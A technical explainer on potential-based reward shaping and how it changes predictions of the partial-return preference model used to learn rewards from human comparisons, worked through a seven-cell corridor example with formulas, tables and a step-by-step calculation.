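# Potential-Based Shaping and Preferences Computed from Summed Rewards

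## Rewards, trajectory segments and potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and the total measures the agent's success. Potential-based shaping adds extra reward to individual steps without changing which behaviour is best overall. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in "Policy invariance under reward transformations" (1999), and researchers have since used shaping mostly to give agents hints in tasks where the real reward comes rarely or late.

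Reward functions are hard to write by hand, so many researchers now infer them from human judgements. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm then looks for the reward function that best explains many such choices. This requires a model of how rewards produce choices, which is usually that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Shaping changes the rewards of single steps, so anyone who combines it with this method needs to know how the two interact.

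### States, policies and optimal values

The standard description of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. The reward function assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s, by action a, to next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the current state, possibly with some randomness.

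The return is the sum of all rewards from some point onwards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1, and at γ = 1 there is no discounting. An episode is one run of the task, and a terminal state is one in which the episode ends. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) treat a terminal state as one that the agent can never leave and that gives zero reward forever, so that the same formulas cover tasks that end and tasks that go on indefinitely.

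An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Three quantities describe it:

- V*(s), the optimal value, is the expected return from state s when every later action is optimal.
- Q*(s, a), the optimal action value, is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.
- A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), the optimal advantage, is the difference between them. It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, since no action can do better than the best one.

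One example is a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6 by their distance from a goal in cell 0. The agent moves one cell per step, towards the goal or away from it, except in cell 6, the closed end, where it can only move towards the goal. Every step has a reward of −1, transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The best policy is to walk straight to the goal, so V* is minus the distance, for example −4 in cell 4, −1 in cell 1 and 0 at the goal.

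From cell 4, a step towards the goal has a reward of −1 and leads to a state with value −3, so its Q* is −4 and its A* is 0. A step away also has a reward of −1 but leads to a state with value −5, so its Q* is −6. Its A* is −2 because the agent uses one extra step going out and another coming back.

When γ = 1, the sum of an endless run of rewards may not be finite. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) therefore assumes either a limit on the number of steps or a zero-reward goal that the agent can reach from anywhere, with negative rewards in all other states. The corridor meets the second condition. An agent that paces up and down it forever has a return of minus infinity, so any policy that reaches the goal does better.

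### Segments and the partial-return preference model

The clips that people compare are segments, which are short stretches of behaviour made up of a start state followed by actions and the states they lead to. A segment of n actions contains n + 1 states. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), both segments in a comparison have the same length, and neither includes reward information. The person sees only what the agent did, and the algorithm has to infer the rewards from the person's choice.

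The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it, here without discounting. The partial-return preference model turns the partial returns of two segments into a probability:

P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the two partial returns, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of their difference. If the first segment has a partial return of −2 and the second has −3, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 0.73. If the partial returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. The formula depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both partial returns does not change the prediction.

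In statistics, this form is called the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and Knox and colleagues note that economics and psychology have a version called the Luce–Shepard choice rule. The model makes two separate assumptions. The first is that people's choices are noisy, but they choose the option with the higher score more often than not, and more reliably as the gap widens. The second is that the score is the partial return and nothing else. Someone could accept the logistic curve and still doubt that people add up rewards, and most of the dispute over the model concerns the second assumption.

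Skalse and colleagues also multiply both sums in the formula by an inverse temperature β. At β = 3, the same difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.73. Tripling every reward would have the same effect, so Knox and colleagues mostly leave β at 1 and rely on the size of the rewards instead.

To learn a reward function, the algorithm searches for rewards that make the observed choices probable. The usual measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first segment and 1.31 if the person chose the second. The algorithm adjusts the rewards to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. Because it never observes rewards directly and learns about them only through the preference model, a wrong assumption in that model affects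 the learned rewards.

The assumption is very common. Knox and colleagues cite a dozen works that make it, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences and later work on training language models. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes learning from segment preferences without a separate reward model, still describes the undiscounted partial return as the basis of most existing work. Knox and colleagues think the assumption is flawed and propose scoring a segment by its regret, a measure of how far its actions fell short of optimal ones.

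### Adding reward without changing the best policy

Extra rewards can easily spoil a task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the best-known case, from a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for progress, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. The same can happen in the corridor if every step towards the goal gets a bonus of 3 and there is no matching penalty for steps away. A step forward then has a reward of 2 and a step back a reward of −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes out and back, and it does better to pace forever than to finish.

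Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this with a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state. Shaping then adds the following term to the reward of every transition from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Roughly speaking, an agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses it again when it leaves. If Φ is 5 in cell 3 of the corridor and 0 everywhere else, the step from cell 4 into cell 3 has a reward of −1 + 5 = 4. The agent can't collect this reward repeatedly without also leaving cell 3, and every step out, in either direction, has a reward of −1 − 5 = −6. An agent that starts in cell 3 and walks straight to the goal collects −6, −1 and −1, a return of −8 instead of −3 without shaping. If it first steps back to cell 4, it collects −6, 4, −6, −1 and −1, a return of −10 instead of −5. Shaping lowers both returns by 5, so the detour still lowers the return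 by 2.

The general argument is just as short. Let an episode pass through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_N. The shaping terms, with their discounts, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

Each potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so these terms cancel and leave γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, it is zero if the terminal state has potential zero. In both cases, shaping changes the return by −Φ(s₀). Because s₀ is fixed before the agent acts, every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount, and the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

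The cancellation holds along every possible path, so it also holds for the average over paths, however likely each one is. The result therefore covers any transition dynamics, including dynamics that the designer of the shaping term does not know. As Bahrpeyma notes, shaping therefore lowers Q*(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. V*(s) falls by the same amount, so the optimal advantages do not change.

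### In what sense the form is necessary

The theorem also has a converse. As Bahrpeyma restates it, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward on transitions, apart from rescaling, that preserves the optimal policies without further assumptions about the transitions or the original rewards. Other additions may well preserve them in a particular task, but none does so in every task.

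In the corridor, for instance, a designer could add a penalty of 4 to every step away from the goal. This penalty is not potential-based, because undiscounted potential terms cancel around any loop, whereas a trip out and back now loses 4 more than before. It is still harmless, since the best policy never steps away from the goal. Now suppose that cell 6 has a door that leads to the goal in one step. From cell 5, the best route without the penalty is back to cell 6 and through the door, for a total reward of −2. The penalty lowers that total to −6, so the agent does better to walk the 5 steps to the goal, for a total of −5. The same penalty now changes the best policy because the dynamics are different.

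The original proof of the converse requires that every transition between states be conceivable, but designers can usually rule some out. They know that an agent on a grid cannot jump across the room, for example, even if they do not know where the walls are. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that a much weaker condition is enough: wherever two different next states are possible, the dynamics might let the agent choose between them by its action. Potential-based shaping with bounded potentials is then still the only safe addition. The converse therefore applies to many realistic cases of partial knowledge, though a designer who knows the dynamics completely has more freedom.

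### Why terminal states need a potential of zero

The cancellation left a term γ^N Φ(s_N), which matters in a task that ends because the agent's actions influence both where an episode ends and how long it takes. If the term differs between endings, it can reward the agent for choosing the wrong one.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, each one step away from a state with potential 0. Entering the first gives a reward of 100 and entering the second gives 0, so the agent should choose the first. Suppose the potential is 10 in the first terminal state and 1000 in the second. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the values are 109 and 900. If both terminal potentials are zero, the values return to 100 and 0, and the agent prefers the first.

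Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the condition by noting that shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next transition. The last state has no next transition, so the agent keeps what it received on arrival. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward from the final step, but he now points out that this is not enough, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier, in the states just before the end.

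Adding a constant c to every reward can cause the same difficulty. Müller and Kudenko observe that when γ is below 1, this is equivalent to shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task that never ends, the optimal policy stays the same. In a task that ends, the potential is not zero in the terminal state, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy is preserved. Suppose the corridor had a discount factor of 0.9. A bonus of 2 on every step, equivalent to a potential of −20 in every cell including the goal, would turn each −1 into +1. From cell 1, the agent could then finish for a return of 1 or pace forever for a return of 10, so its best policy would be never to reach the goal.

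The potential at the end of an episode doesn't have to be zero, as long as the leftover term is the same whatever the agent does. The corridor has a single goal and no discounting, so a potential of 7 at the goal would add 7 to the total reward of every episode that finishes and leave the best route unchanged. With several possible endings, or with discounting and episodes of different lengths, a nonzero potential usually makes the leftover term depend on what the agent does. Setting the final potential to zero is a simple rule that works in every case.

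The rule also covers episodes that stop because time has run out. The last state of such an episode counts as terminal for that run, even if the agent passes through it in another run. Ignoring this may matter little when the time limit is long and γ is below 1. For a navigation task with a limit of 324 steps, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) finds that the gap between two policies' returns can shift by at most 2γ^324 times the largest potential, which is about 8 percent of that potential at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, this bound does not shrink as the time limit grows.

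As long as the potential is zero in terminal states, the designer of the corridor can choose any potentials for the other cells without changing the best policy, which is to walk straight to the goal. But a person who compares two segments sees only a few steps of an episode. A segment may end in cell 3, just after shaping has added 5 to the reward and before it has subtracted that 5 again. Does shaping then change the preferences that the partial-return model predicts?

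## Calculating how shaping changes a segment's sum and a predicted preference

Usually it does, because the extra 5 stays in the segment's sum. If the shaping and the preference model treat discounting the same way, the change in a prediction depends only on each segment's length and the potentials of its first and last states.

### Cancelling the potentials in the middle

Consider a segment of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Without discounting, shaping adds one term per step to the partial return:

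[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel in the sum. Suppose the agent walks from cell 5 to cell 2, and the four cells on its path have potentials 1, 4, 2 and 6. Shaping adds 3, −2 and 4 over the three steps, a total of 5, which equals 6 − 1. If the second potential were 400 instead of 4, the first two steps would add 399 and −398, and the total would still be 5.

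The potentials of the middle states cancel in a segment of any length, with or without discounting, just as they do over a whole episode. Over n steps, shaping adds Φ(end) − Φ(start) to the segment's sum without discounting, and γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) with it. Skalse et al. and Jenner et al. both state this formula for finite stretches of behaviour. Unlike a whole episode, a segment can stop in any state, and that state's potential remains in the sum.

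Jenner and colleagues compare shaping to a force field in physics, in which the energy needed to move between two points depends on those points and not on the route. Similarly, a walker's net gain in height is the final height minus the starting height, whatever the route.

Anyone who knows the potential function and a clip's first and last states can calculate the endpoint term. They don't need to know the task's own rewards or its transition probabilities.

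### From endpoint terms to log-odds

The effect on a prediction is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, while probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 have log-odds of about 1 and −1. In the partial-return preference model, the log-odds of preferring the first segment are R₁ − R₂.

Shaping adds an endpoint term to each partial return. If E₁ and E₂ are the two endpoint terms, the log-odds become

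(R₁ + E₁) − (R₂ + E₂) = (R₁ − R₂) + (E₁ − E₂)

The change is therefore the first segment's endpoint term minus the second's. Without discounting, this is

E₁ − E₂ = [Φ(end₁) − Φ(start₁)] − [Φ(end₂) − Φ(start₂)]

The change in log-odds is the same whatever the original rewards were, but the change in probability depends on them because the logistic curve flattens towards both ends. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but raises 0.982 only to 0.998.

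If the preference model has an inverse temperature β, shaping changes the log-odds by β(E₁ − E₂). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assume a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, since people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. The predicted probability is then 0.9 times the logistic value plus 0.05, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Shaping still adds E₁ − E₂ inside the logistic function, but the log-odds of the final prediction change by less than that.

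### Two segments in the corridor

In the corridor of seven cells, the first segment runs from cell 5 through cell 4 to cell 3, towards the goal, and the second runs from cell 3 through cell 4 to cell 5, away from it. Every step has a reward of −1, so both partial returns are −2, and the model predicts a probability of 0.5 that the first segment is preferred. Knox and colleagues open their paper with a similar pair on a grid and suspect that readers will prefer the segment that moves towards the goal.

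Now add shaping with the potential Φ = cV*, where c is any fixed number. V* is minus the distance to the goal, so the potential is −5c in cell 5 and −3c in cell 3. The endpoint terms are

E₁ = −3c − (−5c) = 2c

E₂ = −5c − (−3c) = −2c

The original log-odds were 0, so the new log-odds are 4c. Each step towards the goal now has a reward of −1 + c and each step away has a reward of −1 − c, which gives the following sums and predictions.

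| c | Reward for a step towards the goal | Reward for a step away | First segment's sum | Second segment's sum | Probability of preferring the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0.982 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.018 |

With the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues make, the last two probabilities would be 0.934 and 0.066.

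Potentials of this size are realistic. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper that introduced potential-based shaping, describes an experiment on a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. One potential was a rough estimate of V*, minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and another was half that estimate. With the full estimate, each cell of progress raises the potential by 1.25. A segment of two successful moves towards the goal would then have an endpoint term of 2.5, and a segment of two moves away would have −2.5. The log-odds of preferring the first segment would be 5, which gives a predicted probability of 0.993, although both segments have a partial return of −2 before shaping.

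With c = −1, shaping rewards each step away from the goal more than each step towards it, so nobody would choose this value to help an agent learn. The policy-invariance theorem still allows it, and a search that fits rewards to people's choices has no built-in mechanism for avoiding it.

### Why the best policy is the same for every c

The best policy in the corridor is to walk straight to the goal at both c = 1 and c = −1, although the table makes it look as if the agent should behave differently in the two cases. For an undiscounted task, Klassen gives the theorem under three conditions: the number of states is finite, there is a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy is certain to reach that state eventually. The corridor fails the last condition because an agent could pace up and down forever, so it needs a separate argument.

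Take first the routes that reach the goal. An agent that starts in cell k and takes u steps away from the goal at some point must take k + u steps towards it. The total reward is

(k + u)(−1 + c) + u(−1 − c) = −k − 2u + ck

Shaping adds the same amount, ck, to the sum of every route from cell k. For any c, each step away and the step back that undoes it still lower the sum by 2 in total. At c = −1, for example, the step away has a reward of 0 and the step back has a reward of −2. The best route therefore has u = 0.

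If an agent never reaches the goal, its total after n steps is −n plus the potential of its current cell minus the potential of its starting cell. Potentials in the corridor differ by at most six times the size of c, while −n falls without limit, so the return is minus infinity and every route that reaches the goal is better. A randomized policy only mixes routes that reach the goal and routes that don't, so it can't do better than the direct route.

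The second half of the argument requires a finite corridor. Suppose the corridor continued forever past cell 6. At c = −1 the potential equals the distance from the goal, so each step away raises it by 1, which cancels the step's reward of −1. An agent that walks away forever therefore has a return of 0, while an agent that walks to the goal from cell 4 collects −2 four times, for a return of −8. The best policy would now be to walk away forever, even though that policy has a return of minus infinity without shaping. A positive c does not cause this problem, because it makes the reward for each step away lower than it is without shaping.

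### The same segments with discounting

Now let γ be 0.9, both in the shaping and in the preference model, and let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. This is no longer the optimal value, which is about −4.1 in cell 5 with discounting, but the calculation works for any potential. Both segments have a discounted partial return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, so the prediction without shaping is again 0.5. The endpoint terms are

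E₁ = 0.81 × (−3) − (−5) = 2.57

E₂ = 0.81 × (−5) − (−3) = −1.05

The log-odds are 2.57 + 1.05 = 3.62, and the probability of preferring the first segment is about 0.974. The potential at the goal is zero and the other potentials are bounded, so the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal.

Without discounting, the two endpoint terms were 2 and −2 at c = 1. With discounting, they are no longer equal and opposite, because only the last potential is multiplied by 0.81. All the potentials are negative, so this raises both terms. Far from the goal, the increase is large enough to reward steps away from it. In a longer corridor, a segment that moves away from the goal from cell 10 to cell 12 would have an endpoint term of 0.81 × (−12) + 10 = 0.28. Müller and Kudenko derive the general result that when γ is below 1 and the potentials are negative, a small enough drop in potential still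 earns a positive shaping reward.

The prediction in that part of the corridor still has the same direction. The reverse segment, from cell 12 to cell 10, has an endpoint term of 3.90, and the difference between the two segments' terms is 3.62, the same as closer to the goal. The sign of one endpoint term therefore doesn't determine which segment shaping favors in a comparison.

Discounting also makes the endpoint term depend on length. The direct two-step walk from cell 5 to cell 3 has an endpoint term of 2.57. A detour that makes the walk four steps long raises the term to 3.03, since γ⁴ is about 0.656. This is why Jenner and colleagues compare only finite routes of the same length when they define rewards whose sum is independent of the route.

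### When the shaping has a discount and the preference model does not

A designer can easily combine a discounted shaping term with an undiscounted preference model by accident. Christiano and colleagues describe the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning as a discounted sum of rewards, but their preference model adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting. They suggest that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within the clip, and add that explicit discounting would also be reasonable. Knox and colleagues likewise set the discount factor to 1 in most of their reward learning, but note that current deep reinforcement learning needs a lower discount factor for training than the task has. A designer who shapes the rewards for such an agent will use its γ, perhaps 0.99, and may then put the shaped rewards into a preference model that does not discount.

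For three steps, the shaping terms now add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂)]

The agent gains γ times the potential of a middle state on arrival but loses the whole potential on leaving, so a fraction 1 − γ remains. For any length, the total is

γΦ(end) − Φ(start) − (1 − γ) × (sum of the potentials of all states in between)

The two corridor segments from before hardly show the problem because both pass through cell 4, so the middle state contributes equally to both totals. With γ = 0.9 in the shaping only, the totals are 2.7 and −1.1, and the probability is 0.978 instead of 0.974.

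Two segments start and end in cell 4, one passing through cell 3 and the other through cell 5. Each has a partial return of −2 before shaping. If the preference model used the same discount as the shaping, the endpoint terms would be equal and the prediction would stay at 0.5. Because the discounts differ, shaping adds 0.7 to the segment through cell 3 and 0.9 to the segment through cell 5. The model then gives the segment through cell 3 a 0.45 probability of being preferred, even though cell 3 is closer to the goal and has the higher potential. A higher potential in the middle of a segment lowers the segment's sum, which is probably the opposite of what the designer intended.

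The effect is small here because there is only one middle state, but it grows with the length of the segment. Suppose γ is 0.99 and two segments of 50 steps have the same first state, the same last state and the same sum of original rewards. If the potentials of the first segment's 49 middle states are 10 higher on average than those of the second, shaping lowers the log-odds of preferring the first by 0.01 × 49 × 10 = 4.9, and the predicted probability of preferring it drops from 0.5 to about 0.007.

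None of this affects the best policy, provided that the agent is trained with the same γ as in the shaping term. The designer can make the middle potentials cancel again by discounting the partial returns in the preference model by that γ. Removing γ from the shaping term would also restore the cancellation in an undiscounted sum, but the theorem would then no longer guarantee that the best policy stays the same for an agent that discounts. Suppose the agent in the corridor has a discount factor of 0.9 and the designer adds Φ(next) − Φ(current), where Φ is three times the distance. A step towards the goal now has a reward of −4 and a step away has a reward of 2. From cell 5, walking straight to the goal has a return of about −16.4, while pacing between cells 5 and 6 forever has a return of about −8.4, so walking straight to the goal is no longer the best policy.

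### Why a constant potential makes no difference at equal length

Suppose the potential is the same number k in every state, including terminal states. Without discounting, every shaping term is k − k = 0. For a segment of n steps, the endpoint term is −(1 − γⁿ)k with matching discounts, and the shaping total is −n(1 − γ)k with the mismatch. In each case, the only property of the segment that affects the amount is its length, so two segments of equal length receive the same amount, which cancels in the comparison.

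The same is true when a designer adds a constant to a potential that varies from state to state. In the corridor, the segments between cells 10 and 12 gave the same log-odds of 3.62 as the segments between cells 3 and 5 because moving both segments seven cells further out lowers all the potentials involved by 7.

Knox and colleagues show that adding a constant directly to every reward also doesn't affect these comparisons, since it raises both sums by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to an average of zero before training the agent, because their comparisons don't determine the rewards' overall level.

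A constant k in the potential can change the predicted preference when the segments have different lengths. If k is 10 and γ is 0.9 throughout, a segment of two steps has an endpoint term of −1.9 and a segment of three steps has −2.71, so the log-odds of preferring the shorter one rise by 0.81. Skalse and colleagues also allow comparisons with an empty segment, whose sum is always zero. The exact reward of a single step can then be calculated from the probability of preferring that step to an empty segment, given enough data to measure the probability precisely.

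A potential of 10 in every cell of the corridor except the goal, where it is zero, is not constant in this sense. Without discounting, a segment that ends at the goal has an endpoint term of −10, while one that stays within the other cells has a term of 0. Segments that reach a terminal state need particular attention because the safe rule sets the potential to zero there. Such a segment may also be shorter than the one it is compared with. Knox and colleagues note that it can still count as full length if the agent remains in the terminal state with zero reward. Because the potential there is zero, the extra steps add no shaping.

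### The calculation step by step

1. Write down the first state, the last state and the number of steps n of each segment. If one segment reaches a terminal state early, extend it with zero-reward steps in that state.
2. Look up the potentials of the four states.
3. Calculate each endpoint term: Φ(end) − Φ(start) without discounting, or γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) if the shaping and the preference model use the same γ. If only the shaping uses γ, calculate γΦ(end) − Φ(start) and subtract (1 − γ) times the sum of the potentials in between.
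4. Subtract the second segment's result from the first's. This is the change in log-odds, before any factor β.
5. Add the difference between the original partial returns, R₁ − R₂, and multiply by β if the model has one.
6. Apply the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), to the result x. If the model allows for random answers, make that adjustment last.

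## Checking which comparisons change under shaping

The calculation so far requires the potential function, which is often unknown. An algorithm that learns rewards from choices may return any of several reward functions that differ only by shaping, and a designer may want to know whether the choice among them could change the computed preference between two given segments. The designer can check this with a simple test that uses the first and last states of each segment.

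### Matching two lists of states

For two segments of equal length, without discounting, shaping changes the log-odds of preferring the first by

[Φ(end₁) + Φ(start₂)] − [Φ(start₁) + Φ(end₂)]

Put the two states in the first bracket on a plus list and the two states in the second bracket on a minus list. If both lists contain the same states the same number of times, the brackets cancel for every potential function. This can happen in two ways:

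- The segments have the same start and the same end.
- Each segment returns to its own start.

If the lists differ, some state x appears more often on one list than on the other. Let x have a potential of h and every other state a potential of 0. The log-odds then change by mh, where m is the number of times x appears on the plus list minus the number of times it appears on the minus list. Since m is not zero, some h produces any chosen probability P strictly between 0 and 1:

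h = [ln(P/(1 − P)) − (R₁ − R₂)] / m

In the corridor, the segment from cell 5 to cell 3 and its reverse both have a partial return of −2. Cell 3 appears twice on the plus list, so m is 2. A potential of 2.3 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere raises the predicted preference for the first segment from 0.5 to 0.99, and a potential of −2.3 lowers it to 0.01. The best policy is the same in all three cases. If the preference model allows for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues' model does, shaping can move the predicted preference only between 0.05 and 0.95.

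Terminal states must have a potential of zero, so they drop off both lists. Two segments with the same start therefore also pass the test if both end in terminal states, even different ones. If only one of them ends in a terminal state, the lists have different lengths and can't match.

When the shaping and the preference model both discount by γ, the change becomes

γⁿ[Φ(end₁) − Φ(end₂)] − [Φ(start₁) − Φ(start₂)]

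The potential of an end state now counts for less than the potential of a start state, so the two can no longer cancel. For shaping to leave a comparison unchanged, the segments must have the same start and either the same end or ends that are both terminal states. Two segments that each return to their own start no longer qualify if those starts differ. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of minus the distance, a walk from cell 4 to cell 3 and back has an endpoint term of 0.76, while a walk from cell 2 to cell 1 and back has one of 0.38. Shaping therefore moves the predicted probability that the first walk is preferred from 0.5 to 0.59.

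The table applies the test to some pairs in the corridor. For the last pair, suppose cell 6 has an exit to a second terminal state. The first segment reaches the goal in three steps and waits there for one step.

| First segment | Second segment | Without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 4 | never changes | never changes |
| 4, 3, 4 | 2, 1, 2 | never changes | can change |
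| 5, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | can change | can change |
| 4, 3, 2 | 4, 5, 6 | can change | can change |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 5, 6, exit | never changes | never changes |

The original corridor, without the extra exit, has 20 different two-step segments that start outside the goal, which make 190 pairs. Without discounting, only 45 of these pairs pass, and in each of them both segments end where they started. With discounting, only 4 pass.

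All of this assumes that the shaping and the preference model use the same discount factor. If they don't, the potentials of the intermediate states also affect the comparison.

### What the answers can reveal about the potentials

If a dataset contains only comparisons that pass the test, each answer has the same probability under every shaped version of a reward function. The cross-entropy loss is therefore the same for all versions, and collecting more answers to comparisons of this kind doesn't help tell them apart.

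A comparison that fails the test can distinguish between versions of the reward. Suppose people choose the segment from cell 5 to cell 3 over its reverse 88 percent of the time, and they judge by the sum of rewards. The log-odds are 2. If each step had a reward of −1 before shaping, then 2[Φ(3) − Φ(5)] = 2, so the potential is higher in cell 3 than in cell 5 by 1. This pair determines only that difference, and finding the remaining potentials requires other pairs.

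Some potentials leave a comparison unchanged even when the pair fails the test. Let the odd-numbered cells of the corridor have a potential of 5 and the even-numbered cells a potential of 0. Two steps lead from an odd cell to an odd cell or from an even cell to an even cell, so the endpoint term is zero for every two-step segment except the one that steps from cell 1 into the goal and waits there, which has a term of −5. Without that segment, no comparison of two-step segments would reveal this potential unless the preference model discounts.

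### How much infinite data would determine

Skalse and colleagues ask how much we could learn about a reward function from infinitely many comparisons if people chose exactly as the model assumes. They consider segments of any length, which they call trajectory fragments, and full trajectories, which begin in an initial state of the task and never stop. An episode that ends counts as a full trajectory because the agent stays in the terminal state forever. For both types, they study noisy labels, which follow the logistic formula, and noiseless labels, where people always choose the option with the larger sum. The discount factor is below 1 throughout.

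| What people compare | Noisy labels | Noiseless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | The exact reward of every possible transition | At best, the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number; in some tasks, only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Full trajectories from initial states | The rewards up to shaping whose potential is equal in all initial states | No more than this, and not the scale of the rewards |

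None of these data determine the rewards of transitions that never occur in them.

The result for noisy fragments means that any shaping can be detected. It depends on comparing a single step with an empty segment, which determines the step's exact reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are very flexible and leave limits on length to future work. Most datasets compare only segments of equal length, which gives less information about the rewards. For example, comparing single steps with each other determines the differences between their rewards, but not a constant added to all of them.

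In the corridor, shaping can't produce that constant, because a potential that raises the reward of a step from cell 4 to cell 3 lowers the reward of the step back by the same amount. Equal-length comparisons can therefore change under shaping, which doesn't affect the best policy, but they don't change under a constant bonus per step, which may lead the agent never to finish. Knox and colleagues met this problem in grid tasks that end at a goal, where the partial-return model performed very badly without a special fix, whether the preferences came from people or from a program. They suspect that the problem is one reason researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

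Adding a constant to the reward changes the prediction for some equal-length pairs if the algorithm keeps the reward in terminal states at zero. For example, if every step outside the goal gains 2, the segment 1, 0, 0 gains 2 and the segment 2, 1, 0 gains 4, where 0 is the goal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that additional segment pairs reduced the ambiguity about the constant. With these pairs, the partial-return model's learned rewards led to near-optimal behaviour more often in every dataset.

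For full trajectories, shaping changes each return by −Φ(s₀). If all initial states have the same potential, every return changes by the same amount, so no comparison changes. Comparisons change only between trajectories whose initial states have different potentials. Suppose episodes in the corridor can start in cell 4 or cell 6. The direct routes have returns of −4 and −6, so the model predicts that the shorter one is preferred with probability 0.88. A potential of 2 in cell 6 and 0 in cell 4 lowers the second return to −8 and raises the probability to 0.98.

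Only such shaping escapes detection. Noisy comparisons determine every return up to a common constant, so two reward functions that produce the same comparisons must give returns that differ by the same constant on every trajectory from an initial state. If two of these trajectories follow the same route to a reachable state s and then separate, the difference between the two functions' returns from s onward must be the same on both continuations. This difference therefore depends only on s. If we call it Φ(s), a short calculation shows that the two rewards for any step from s to s′ differ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

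### Why noisy labels reveal more than noiseless ones

People's mistakes make the data more informative. With logistic noise, the frequency of mistakes shows how much larger one sum is than the other, while noiseless labels show only which is larger.

In the corridor, the potential Φ = cV* makes the segment from cell 5 to cell 3 preferable to its reverse for every positive c. Noiseless labels for this pair are therefore the same at c = 0.5 and c = 1, while the noisy model predicts preference probabilities of 0.881 and 0.982. The noiseless labels still reveal the sign of c.

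Losing the size of reward differences can also hide which policy is best. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. Noiseless comparisons rank winning above safety and safety above losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is the better action only at 11. Noisy labels would distinguish the two prizes in principle, though the difference is tiny. A person would choose safety over winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if the prize were 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were 11. A real dataset may therefore be too small to identify rewards that infinite data would identify.

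The second example is deterministic. An agent can leave a state directly for a reward of −10 or take a detour of two steps with equal rewards. The detour is better if each step has a reward of −4, for a total of −8, but worse if each has a reward of −6, for a total of −12. Noiseless comparisons of single steps are the same in both cases, because each step of the detour has a higher reward than the exit. Longer segments would help, since people could compare the whole detour with the exit.

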